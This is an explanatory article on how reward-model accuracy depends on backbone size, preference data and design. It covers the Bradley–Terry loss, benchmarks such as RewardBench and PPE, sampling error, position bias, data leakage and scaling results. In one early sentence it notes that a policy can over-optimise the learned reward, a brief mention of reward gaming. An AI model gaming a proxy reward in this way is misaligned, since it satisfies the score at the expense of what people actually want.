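# How reward-model accuracy depends on model size, training data and design

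## What is a reward model, and how do the three designs differ?

A reward model scores or compares a language model's responses to a prompt. Developers build it on a pretrained language model, called the backbone, and train it to match preference labels from people or other AI systems. They use its scores to pick the best of several responses or to train another language model to write better ones. A reward model's accuracy is how often it matches labels not used in its training. Accuracy varies with the size of the backbone, the amount and quality of the preference data, and the form of the output, which can be a single number, a written verdict or a probability distribution.

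Reward models became a standard part of language-model training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model, now called the policy, by sampling its responses and rating them with the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, followed these steps with about 40 contractors as labellers and some 33,000 prompts for the reward model. The reward model's ratings replace the contractors' in the last step because the contractors could not rate every response that the policy produces during training.

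Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists data selection as another use, in which developers score a pool of responses and fine-tune a language model on the best of them.

For some tasks an ordinary program can do this work. Unit tests can check code, and a mathematics result can be compared with a stored answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers need problems with accessible answers, and that many give only one verdict at the end of a long solution. Advice on calming one's nerves before a presentation, for example, has no stored answer. General-purpose training therefore still depends on learned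 reward models, as Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Current practice combines the two methods, and Lambert says preference training mostly handles style and other subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He also warns that the learned score is at best a proxy for what people want, so a policy can over-optimise it.

### From a preference pair to a score

A reward model is usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the better response. Labellers often rank more than two responses at once. InstructGPT's developers had them rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt overlap, so when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The team instead kept all the pairs from each prompt together as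 one batch element.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the labels are judgements, unlike the ground truth of a mathematical dataset. They depend on instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which puts a rough ceiling on how accurately any reward model can predict a single labeller's choices. If every pair has a majority view and each labeller gives it with the same probability, 73% agreement implies that this probability is about 84%. A model that always returned the majority view would then still miss about one label in six.

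To score a response, the system joins it to the prompt and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The backbone converts the tokens into vectors of numbers, layer by layer. In ordinary text generation, a final unembedding layer turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. InstructGPT's developers removed that layer and trained the model to output a single number instead. The small network that produces this number is called the reward head. In the default form that Lambert describes, the reward head is one linear layer that multiplies the final token's vector by a set of learned weights to produce the reward.

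Preference pairs contain winners and losers but no target scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. For responses A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), it gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner:

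loss = −ln P(winner preferred to loser).

If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4, the difference d is 0.8, and the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the labeller chose A and 1.17 if the labeller chose B. The size of the correction to each score equals the probability the model assigned to the response the labeller rejected, so it is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Once the chosen response scores 4 points higher than the other, the correction is only about 0.02, and the pair has almost no further effect on training.

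*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 100 to both scores would leave the 69% unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, and a score of 1.2 does not by itself mean that a response is good. To set the zero point, InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores before reinforcement learning so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model ranks the labelled winner higher, depends only on the sign of the difference, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 0.8.

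### Three outputs for the same pair

A discriminative reward model, also called a scalar reward model, scores each response independently of the others, for example 1.2 for response A and 0.4 for response B. Its scores therefore put any set of responses in one consistent order.

A generative reward model keeps the unembedding layer and outputs its judgement as text. In the common pairwise form, its input contains an instruction, the prompt and both responses, and training raises the probability of the token that names the response labelled as better. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this training loss with the scalar model's. Both are the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, but the scalar design derives that probability from two separate scores, whereas the generative design produces it directly after processing both responses together.

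For the example pair, an answer-only judge writes "A", and the probability of that token might be 0.69, which corresponds to the Bradley–Terry figure. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response rather than for each pair. According to *RRC*, the usual solution is to compare the response with a reference response from the same policy and use the probability that it wins as the reward. A reasoning judge writes an analysis before its verdict, and the analysis has usually settled the outcome by then. Wang and colleagues report in *RRC* that the token probabilities often collapse and make poor graded rewards.

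Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that scalar scores cannot produce. Verdicts can also depend on the order of the two responses in the input. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists this position bias among the faults of AI feedback. Some generative models avoid both problems by rating one response at a time.

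A distributional reward model returns a range of possible rewards for each response, with a probability attached to each reward. Suppose that both ranges are bell curves, centred on 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5, a reward drawn at random for A exceeds one drawn for B 87% of the time. If each has a standard deviation of 1.5, the figure falls to 65%. The averages and the ranking are the same in both cases, so a single reward per response would not show this difference. The argument for this design is that labellers disagree. If half of them would rate A at 2.4 and half at 0, the average is still 1.2, but that matches neither group's rating. Some distributional models can represent only a single bell curve, while the diffusion reward model (DRM) that Wang and colleagues built represents the distribution with random samples. For ordinary benchmarks and for RLHF,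 DRM averages its samples into one number.

Surveys classify reward models differently. Zhong and colleagues divide them into discriminative, generative and implicit models. An implicit model has no reward head and derives a reward from the probabilities that a preference-trained language model assigns to a response. Zhong and colleagues report that implicit models generally do worse at reward modelling than models trained for the purpose. Their taxonomy has no separate class for distributional models, which are structurally similar to scalar models because both add a new head to the backbone. Some models combine designs. Liu and colleagues describe CLoud, which has one head that writes a critique and another that outputs a number.

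### What each design costs to run

A scalar reward model needs one pass through the backbone per response, and a distributional model needs the same pass plus any extra computation in its head. Wang and colleagues timed three models on 256 benchmark examples, one at a time. A scalar model took 39 milliseconds per example, a distributional model with a fixed grid of quantiles took 48, and DRM took 64. Most of DRM's extra time goes into ten successive steps that turn random noise into a reward. Increasing the number of samples from 1 to 32 added only about one millisecond, because the hardware computes them in parallel.

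An answer-only judge also needs little more than one pass, though its input is longer because it holds both responses. A judge that writes out its reasoning needs much more computation. It generates the reasoning one token at a time, so a verdict that follows 500 tokens of reasoning takes about 500 sequential steps. For systems that must score responses in bulk, Liu and colleagues suggest light models or a cascade of verifiers.

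The difference in compute is larger when ranking a group of responses. To rank 16 responses, a scalar model needs 16 passes, while a pairwise judge that compares every pair needs 120 calls. *RRC* proposes two ways to reduce the number of calls. A sorting procedure needs roughly 64, provided that the verdicts are consistent, and comparing each response only with a few fixed reference responses takes 16 calls per reference. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts multiplies any of the judge's call counts by the number of votes.

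### Matched comparisons

Suppose that a generative judge scores five points above a scalar model on some benchmark. The design may be responsible, but so may a newer backbone or a larger dataset. A matched comparison trains both designs on the same data with the same backbone, so that only the design differs. In *RRC*, for instance, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative model on one preference dataset, both from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. *GRAM* (2025), which introduced another generative reward model, reports comparisons of this kind on that backbone and on the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A strict match requires five things to be equal:

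- The backbone checkpoint, meaning the exact set of trained weights. Equal size is not enough. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the paper behind a widely used benchmark, compared reward models on 977 prompts with responses from eight language models, and found that they lean slightly towards the outputs of their own base model or its family.
- The preference data, pair for pair. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), the researchers trained the same kind of head on the same frozen backbone with 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and accuracy on a common test set still differed. Identical pairs may even carry unequal information. The dataset in *RRC* includes explanations written by the annotators, from which a reasoning judge can learn and which the Bradley–Terry loss ignores.
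- The number of trained parameters. DRM trains a head of 12 million parameters and leaves the 7.5 billion of its backbone frozen, while many scalar models update the entire backbone.
- The effort spent on tuning. The DRM team searched over head sizes and training settings, and the best score for each head configuration ranged from 54.8 to 62.9 on RewardBench 2. That is also one of the five benchmarks in their main results. A competitor that enters the table as published has had no such search on that benchmark.
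- Inference compute. With a single sample per response, the multi-attribute version of DRM scores 56.5 on RewardBench 2. The same trained model scores 65.6 with 32 samples.

Two designs with the same backbone don't use equal compute when one generates hundreds of tokens and the other generates none. To compare them fairly, researchers can report the compute used beside each score, or give the design that uses less an equal amount to use in another way, such as on a larger backbone.

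Leaderboards rarely come close to these conditions, because they collect finished models whose developers chose backbones and data freely. The models listed in Liu and colleagues' survey show how much these choices vary. ArmoRM, a scalar model, has a Llama 3 backbone with 8 billion parameters and was trained on a mixture of public datasets. The later Skywork-Reward models, also scalar, draw on 26 million curated pairs, and some use the newer Qwen3 as their backbone. The generative Reward Reasoning Model starts from a backbone already trained to reason and is then trained further with reinforcement learning on several datasets.

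Scores can differ widely between models of the same design. In the main results table of *Diffusion Reward Models*, ArmoRM averages 62.3 over six scores, while a Skywork model of about the same size averages 76.9, a gap of 14.6 points between two scalar models. DRM, which has a different kind of head, averages 66.2, only 3.9 points above ArmoRM. The best scalar and best distributional models in the table differ in backbone and data as well as in head, so the scalar model's large lead does not show that scalar heads are better. Pan and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for reinforcement learning, where data curation, the choice of algorithm and the sampling procedure all confound the effect of a reward design.

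The DRM team mark the rows for large and closed models as not directly comparable. Their comparison with the quantile model QRM, which they present as controlled, also needs checking. They write that QRM has the same training data and backbone as DRM, but the QRM row has "Llama3.1" in its name, and DRM's frozen encoder comes from a reward model built on Llama 3.

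## What do the benchmarks measure, and when are two scores comparable?

Most published accuracy figures for reward models come from six benchmarks: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Each contains prompts with two or more responses and labels that mark the better ones. The benchmarks differ in how their developers obtained the labels and in how many responses a model must rank at once. A score of 65% would be weak on RewardBench but respectable on the human votes in PPE.

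| Benchmark | Size | Source of the labels | Task | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Known errors, existing ratings and refusal rules, with human checks | Better of two | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | Correctness, with a different check in each domain | Best of four, except for 102 Ties prompts | 25% outside Ties |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs | Votes by chatbot users | Better of two | 50% |
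| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts, 32 responses each | Automatic answer checks | Better of two, and best-of-N | 50% for pairs |
| RMB | 49 scenarios | A language-model judge | Better of two, and best-of-N | 50% for pairs |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, six responses each | Correctness | Three good responses against three bad ones | 50% |
| JudgeBench | 620 pairs | Correctness | Better of two | 50% |

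### Where the labels come from

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs in which one response has a verifiable advantage, such as working code against the same code with a bug. It has four sections of these pairs: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. It also includes a fifth group of older preference test sets, which gets half weight because the labels are noisy. Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling on such sets at 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed with one another.

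About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. The labelling method depends on the domain. In Precise Instruction Following, a program checks whether a response obeys a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u". In Math, the team took a majority vote over many sampled answers and then checked every item by hand. In Factuality, GPT-4o labelled each response as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate response from each set of four. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. In Focus, the rejected responses answer a slightly altered version of the prompt, and the team verified this method rather than each item.

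The Ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model earns credit when it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and more credit when the score gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the two parts of PPE in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. The first uses votes from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. The second uses questions from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. One language model answered each question 32 times, and the test's own checker marked every answer. The team dropped most questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. For the pairwise task, they drew five pairs from the answers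 to each remaining question, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness across 49 real-world scenarios (Zhou and Li, 2026, *RMGAP*). According to *RewardBench 2*, a language model decided which responses in RMB are better, so a high score means that the reward model agrees with that language model. RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts and varies the length and formatting of the responses to test whether a reward model still scores the better content higher. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of responses by GPT-4o and 270 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues say its labels are based on objective correctness in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

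### Human preference and correctness

PPE Preference is the only one of these benchmarks whose labels are all votes from ordinary users. RewardBench 2, PPE Correctness, RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a model can find the correct response, and RewardBench has a similar aim. Predicting which response users prefer and finding the correct one are overlapping abilities, but Frick and colleagues point out that users do not necessarily prefer the correct response.

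Users, like paid labellers, may vote for a confident answer that is wrong, and a reward model that predicts their votes well will then fail on correctness. Style is much less helpful on PPE Correctness, because both answers in a pair come from the same language model and tend to look alike. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judges answers by their verbosity. It averages 46% on the correctness pairs and only 31% on the coding ones, where guessing would score 50%.

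Two scalar models with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbones rank in opposite order on PPE Preference, which is based on votes, and PPE Correctness. In the results that Wang and colleagues compiled, FsfairX scores 63.1 on Preference and 61.1 on Correctness. OffsetBias, which was trained on data meant to counter the biases of automatic judges, scores 59.2 and 64.1. FsfairX therefore leads by 3.9 points on Preference and trails by 3.0 on Correctness.

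Among usable reward models, a RewardBench 2 score seems to be a fair guide to scores on PPE Correctness but a poor guide to scores on PPE Preference, which is based on human votes. *RewardBench 2* tests 17 of its own reward models on several benchmarks and reports that their RewardBench 2 scores correlate at 0.89 with PPE Preference and 0.95 with PPE Correctness. Three of those models were deliberately trained on flipped labels, and their very low scores on every benchmark push the correlations up, which makes the benchmarks look more interchangeable. Without these three, the published scores give correlations of about 0.46 with PPE Preference and 0.81 with PPE Correctness, though the remaining 14 models are a small sample and closely related.

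### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the prompts its developers could have chosen, and another sample of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. For a model with accuracy p on n independent items, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 66% on the 1,865 prompts of RewardBench 2 has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points if every prompt counts equally. But the official score is an unweighted average of six domains, and the smallest domains contribute most of the noise. Ties has 5% of the prompts but makes up a sixth of the score, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. Weighting the domains equally raises the standard error to about 1.3 points, and a 95% interval extends about 2.6 points either side of the score. Scores for single domains are much less certain. An accuracy of 40% on the 160 prompts of Precise Instruction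 Following has a standard error of 3.9 points.

JudgeBench is smaller still. A score of 60% on its 350 GPT-4o pairs has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 65%. Using both of its sets of pairs lowers the standard error to 2.0 points. Wang and colleagues report that ArmoRM scores 53.2% on JudgeBench, which is therefore compatible with guessing.

PPE Preference has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points at 60% accuracy, or slightly more because the accuracy figure leaves out votes for a tie. The standard error for PPE Correctness is harder to estimate, but it lies between 0.4 and 1.0 points. The benchmark has five pairs from each of 2,555 prompts, and these 12,775 comparisons would give a standard error of 0.4 points if all were independent. Pairs from the same prompt are not independent, because a model that handles a question badly may get all five wrong.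 If a model always got all five right or all five wrong, the effective sample would be 2,555 and the standard error 1.0 point.

These figures apply to a single score. When two models answer the same items, their errors overlap, and treating the scores as independent usually overstates the uncertainty about the difference. Suppose model A gets 224 of 350 pairs right (64%) and model B gets 210 (60%). If the scores are treated as independent, the 4-point difference has a standard error of 3.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

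A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the items on which exactly one of the two models is right. Suppose there are 30 of these, 22 in A's favour and 8 in B's. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time, so A is probably better. If there were instead 130 such items, split 72 to 58, the corresponding probability would be about 25%. The models' total scores are the same in both cases, so a reader who has only the two percentages can't tell which case applies. The test needs each model's result on each item, which few leaderboards publish. Lambert and colleagues released the individual scores behind their leaderboard, which makes paired tests possible for the models they ran.

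Models that use random sampling add a second source of variation. Wang and colleagues ran the multi-attribute version of their diffusion model on JudgeBench with ten random seeds. The average score was 57.8, with a 95% interval of 57.4 to 58.3, while the main results table gives 58.6 from a single run. The interval covers only the model's randomness on a fixed set of pairs. The uncertainty from the choice of pairs is several times larger, and running more seeds does not reduce it.

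### Pairwise accuracy against best-of-N accuracy

In a best-of-four task, a reward model must score the labelled winner above all three other responses. Zhou and Li measured pairwise and best-of-four accuracy on the same responses. Each prompt in their benchmark implies a preference for a particular style, and one of its four candidate responses fits that preference. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model, gets 70.0% of the pairwise comparisons right but picks the best of four only 49.2% of the time.

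No formula converts pairwise accuracy into best-of-four accuracy. If the three comparisons were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 70.0% would imply 34% on best-of-four. The actual figure is higher because the comparisons share the winning response, and a model that scores this response highly tends to get all three right. This effect varies between models, so the two metrics can rank models differently. In Wang and colleagues' tables for RMB, InternLM2-7B-Reward scores higher than Eurus-RM-7B on pairs (67.1 to 65.5) but lower on best-of-N (59.5 to 61.1).

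The change of format also explains part of the drop from RewardBench to *RewardBench 2*, where models score about 20 points lower on average. Random guessing scores 50% on the old benchmark but only about 25% on the new one. One of the *RewardBench 2* team's models, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone, scores 88.9 on the old benchmark and 72.6 on the new one. It covers about 78% of the distance from random guessing to a perfect score on the old benchmark and about 63% on the new one. The new benchmark is therefore still harder for this model after correcting for guessing, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

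### Changes to the average

Researchers sometimes drop or reweight parts of a benchmark but keep its name. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests written evaluation guidelines for language-model judges, leaves out the Ties domain because it does not fit the setup. It also sets aside 100 prompts from each remaining domain for development, which leaves 1,263 of the original 1,865 for the test. This design is sensible, but its results are not comparable with official scores.

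Leaving the Ties domain out of the average can reverse a ranking. In the official table, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B scores 76.1 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B scores 75.5. Over the other five domains, the larger model averages 73.6 and the smaller one 77.1.

The first RewardBench has the same problem within a single table. Lambert and colleagues list the judge Prometheus 8x7B at 75.3 and Tulu 2 70B at 76.1, less than a point apart. Prometheus has no result on the older preference sets, so its score averages only the four main sections. Tulu 2 averages 79.0 on those four sections, which makes the gap 3.7 points.

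### Ties, response order and the judge's instructions

Scalar models almost never give two responses exactly the same score, but judges that rate responses from 1 to 10 often do, so their accuracy depends on how evaluators score ties. Suppose a judge gives equal ratings on 30% of pairs and is right on 60% of the rest. Its accuracy is 42% if a tie counts as an error, 57% if a tie earns half a point, and 60% if evaluators exclude ties. *RewardBench 2* gives partial credit, for example half a point for a two-way tie at the top. Zhou and Li count a tie as a failure, because they require the right response to score strictly higher. In their results, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gets 43.8% of pairs right when it rates responses one at a time and 58.2% when it sees them together. Ties probably explain why the first figure is below 50%, the score a model would get by guessing at random without ties.

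Position bias can shift a judge's score by many points. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first on 20% of pairs and gets 70% of the others right. It scores 76% if the labelled winner always comes first, 56% if the winner always comes second, and 66% on average if the order is random. Giving credit only when the judge is right in both orders lowers the score to 56%. Frick and colleagues randomise the positions, and *Beyond Rubrics* shuffles the four responses and averages three runs. Randomisation removes the systematic advantage, but strong position bias still makes a judge's score noisier.

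The wording of the judge's instructions can matter more than either. Frick and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two standard prompts, one from the Arena-Hard evaluation and one from AlpacaEval. Its accuracy on PPE Correctness was 68% with the first and 59% with the second. On the mathematics questions, it was 86% and 63%. A judge's score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. For RewardBench 2, the evaluators tried two ways of prompting each generative model and reported the better result. Scalar models don't use judging instructions, so this choice didn't apply to them.

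Every Factuality item in RewardBench 2 is one on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o had agreed about the best response. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet later scored 73.3% on those items when tested as a judge. The later test used different instructions, and possibly separate ratings instead of a direct choice, which seems to have changed about a quarter of the model's verdicts.

Differences of this kind can change which model wins a published comparison. In their main table, Wang and colleagues give GPT-4o 59.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.8 on JudgeBench. A more detailed table, which uses the Arena-Hard setup for both judges, gives them 54.3 and 54.6. Their own multi-attribute model scores 58.6 in both tables, below both judges in the first and above both in the second. In the text, they report only that their model outperforms the two judges.

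### Overlap with training data

A reward model trained on a test prompt may have learned the answer to that item. RewardBench takes its prompts from published sources, including AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and the mathematics dataset PRM800K, so preference data assembled from public collections may include some of them by accident. RM-Bench shares RewardBench's prompts, so the same overlap could raise both scores, and good results on both are weaker evidence than good results on two benchmarks with separate prompts.

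Later benchmarks include some precautions against leakage. *RewardBench 2* checked its prompts against twenty common evaluations of language models and removed any overlap. That check protects comparisons between reward-model scores and policy results, but it did not cover the preference datasets used to train reward models. Unreleased prompts give better protection, at least until the benchmark becomes public. Frick and colleagues call leakage "a very real possibility" for PPE and note that they can replace the human votes with new ones at any time.

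Test and training data can also share a labeller even when they have no prompts in common. GPT-4o supplied the preferences in the Tulu 3 data, one of the two collections RewardBench 2 used to train its models, and also helped label the benchmark's Factuality domain. With the same five backbones, models trained on the Tulu data score 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on Factuality than models trained on the other collection, Skywork. The models may learn more about facts from the Tulu data, but part of the gain could come from learning GPT-4o's particular idea of accuracy. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Claude also had to agree with each label, which limits this effect but does not remove it.

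### Tuning on the benchmark

When developers try many configurations and keep the one with the best benchmark score, that score tends to overstate its true accuracy. If ten configurations have the same true accuracy and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Choosing the configuration on a separate development set avoids this bias, so the 500 prompts that *Beyond Rubrics* set aside justify the smaller test set. Wang and colleagues searched on RewardBench 2 without a separate development set, so their scores on the other four benchmarks are better evidence.

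A whole field can also tune to a popular leaderboard, as developers copy the data and settings that do well on it. RewardBench 2 reports that scores on the old and new benchmarks agree less closely for outside models than for models trained for the paper, and suggests that some outside models may have adapted to the old benchmark. A large gap between one model's scores on different benchmarks is also a reason for suspicion. In the compilation by Wang and colleagues, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward both score 76.7 on RewardBench 2. On PPE Preference, Nemotron scores 64.2 but QRM-Gemma scores 52.3, barely above chance. QRM-Gemma also scores below 55 on PPE Correctness and on RMB's pairs. Narrow training data, tuning or a fault in how someone ran the model could each produce this pattern. QRM-Gemma's RewardBench 2 score alone would badly mislead a user who wanted a general-purpose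 reward model.

### Top scores and saturation

The highest score in the *RewardBench 2* paper is 84.1, by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model. Two generative judges from the LMUnit family, with backbones of 72 and 70 billion parameters, score 82.1 and 80.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5. The highest score in Wang and colleagues' compilation of September 2026, which omits the leading Skywork model, is 78.2. The general-purpose judges in both tables date from 2025 or earlier, so 84.1 is a record for published reward models of that period but doesn't indicate what the newest language models would score.

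How much models can still improve varies by category. The top model scores 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on Safety, where strong models now differ by only a few items. It scores 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following, where most of the other leading models score below 55%.

The first RewardBench is close to saturated for strong models. By 2024, FsfairX scored 99.4% on the Chat section, which is two errors in 358 pairs, and the overall leader, ArmoRM, scored 97.3% on Reasoning. The exception was Chat Hard, where ArmoRM scored 76.8%. ArmoRM's overall score was 89.0, or 90.8 without the noisy older preference sets. Differences of a point or two near the top of that leaderboard are now weak evidence of which model is better, so the newer benchmarks are better for comparing current designs.

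## How much does a larger backbone improve accuracy?

When developers keep the training data fixed, a larger backbone usually makes a reward model more accurate. On tests with a correct answer, each doubling of the parameter count has typically added one to three percentage points. The gains tend to be smaller when the task is to predict chatbot users' votes.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the model size raised validation accuracy by about 1.8%, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1%. If these are percentage points, going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11 points, and using eight times as much data adds about 3. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the data, began to approach the accuracy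 of a single human labeller. The validation pairs covered the same summarisation task as the training pairs, so the experiment did not test how well larger models handle unfamiliar prompts.

### Loss and the power law

Studies of scale often track the loss, which changes more smoothly than accuracy. They commonly fit a power law:

L = βX^α

Here L is the loss on held-out data, and X is the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the amount of compute. The constant β sets the overall level of the loss, and the negative exponent α determines how fast the loss falls as X grows. Doubling X multiplies the loss by 2^α, whatever the starting value of X.

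A power law can fit the data very well even when doubling the model size reduces the loss only slightly. One group found that reward-model loss scales with model size with an exponent of −0.0425, so doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by only 2.9% and a tenfold increase reduces it by 9.3%. With an exponent of −0.5, each doubling would reduce the loss by 29%. At the fitted exponent, halving the loss would take about 12 million times as many parameters.

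### Why accuracy can rise unevenly

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while the Bradley–Terry loss also depends on the size of the score difference. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy pairs, on which a small model scores the labelled winner 1.0 higher, and 40 hard pairs, on which it scores the winner 0.5 lower. If each doubling of the model's size raises the winner's score relative to the loser's by 0.2 on every pair, the average loss falls steadily over four doublings, from 0.58 to 0.50, 0.43, 0.37 and 0.31. Accuracy stays at 60% for two doublings, then jumps to 100% at the third and stays there. Real benchmarks contain pairs of every difficulty, so accuracy rises more gradually, but it still rises fastest when many pairs have score differences close to zero.

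The loss can also rise while accuracy stays the same, so a rising loss curve doesn't prove that a reward model has become less accurate. Suppose the labels agree with a model's ranking on 65% of pairs. If the model's scores differ by 0.62 on every pair, it predicts a 65% chance that the label favours the higher-scored response, and its average loss is 0.65. A second model that ranks every pair the same way, but with a score difference of 2, is equally accurate but has a loss of 0.83, because the Bradley–Terry loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

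### Forum votes at three model sizes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained scalar reward models on Qwen2.5 backbones with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Their data came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on the answers. For each question, the team sampled two answers with different net votes and labelled the one with more votes as the winner. An answer accepted by the questioner got one extra vote. This produced about 15 million pairs, and the team trained the models on each pair only once.

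All three models used the same learning rate and a batch size of about 10,000 pairs. The team chose the learning rate from trials on the 7B model, whose results changed little across the values they tried. They reported no such trials at 1.5B or 72B, so some of the difference between sizes could come from settings that suit one size better than another.

The team then measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets at successive points in training. The tests came from benchmarks such as RewardBench, PPE, RMB and RM-Bench, so a fall in loss meant that something the model learned from forum votes had carried over to chatbot responses. The results differed between three types of test.

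Adversarial tests contain responses that look good but have a planted fault, such as a factual error or an answer to a slightly different question. At every model size, loss on all three tests fell as a power law in the amount of training data.

The six objective tests use questions about code, mathematics or general knowledge that have a correct answer, or instructions whose responses a program can check. The 1.5B model did not improve on any of these tests. The 7B model improved slightly on one coding test and on instruction following, but its loss rose on harder tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 72B model improved on all six.

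Subjective tests use preferences without a single correct answer. These tests used votes from Chatbot Arena, trained annotators' ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness in RMB. On these tests the loss soon stopped falling, and in some cases it rose. The 7B and 72B models were about equal, but the 1.5B model differed clearly from both.

Wang and colleagues describe the objective results as emergence, meaning an ability that appears only in larger models. The curves show loss, so the jump in accuracy described above cannot be the explanation. But the experiment has only three sizes, 1.5B, 7B and 72B, and a gradual improvement between the last two would look just as abrupt. The results do support the narrower conclusion that the 72B model learned from 15 million forum pairs to recognise correct answers on tests where the 1.5B model learned nothing useful.

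About 12.6 million pairs into the 72B run, the training loss dropped sharply and the gradients briefly spiked. The team interpret this as the point where the model learned a more general representation of preferences. This is still a conjecture, because they describe only one such event, and a fault or an unusual stretch of data could also disturb a training run.

### Why the subjective curves are flat

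Wang and colleagues suggest that style partly explains the flat curves. Longer answers receive more votes on StackExchange, and all the models at first relied on length even more than the voters did. On held-out forum pairs where the voters preferred the longer answer, accuracy reached 82% very early in training. On pairs where they preferred the shorter answer, it started at 57% and rose slowly. Larger models and longer training tended to reduce the reliance on length. If chatbot users or GPT-4 reward length and formatting, a model that has stopped relying on these features will score lower on pairs they labeled.

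To test this idea, the team fitted a logistic regression to the labels of each subjective test, using the reward model's score difference and four style features: length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. With the style features included, the 72B model did better than the 7B model except on GPT-4's labels, where it was still slightly behind. The effect of adding these features also grew with model size and training, as the explanation predicts.

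A best-of-N experiment also favored the larger model. The team generated 256 responses to each prompt in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two evaluations judged by a language model, and had each reward model pick the best one. The 72B model chose shorter responses than the 7B model. In Arena-Hard, the judge is instructed to value concise answers, and the 72B model's choices scored clearly higher. AlpacaEval's instructions don't mention concision, and the two models' raw scores were nearly equal. The difference became clear only after the scores were corrected for length.

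Style therefore explains much of the missing benefit from size, but not why more training data failed to help. The HelpSteer2 curves were also flat, and controlling for style barely changed them. Wang and colleagues call the lack of improvement with more training an open question, and suspect that forum voters and the test labellers also disagree on matters other than style.

Overconfidence is another possible cause, but at best a partial one. A model's loss can rise at constant accuracy if the model grows more confident. But the regression also rescales the model's scores to fit each test, which corrects for confidence that is too high overall, and the curves still did not improve.

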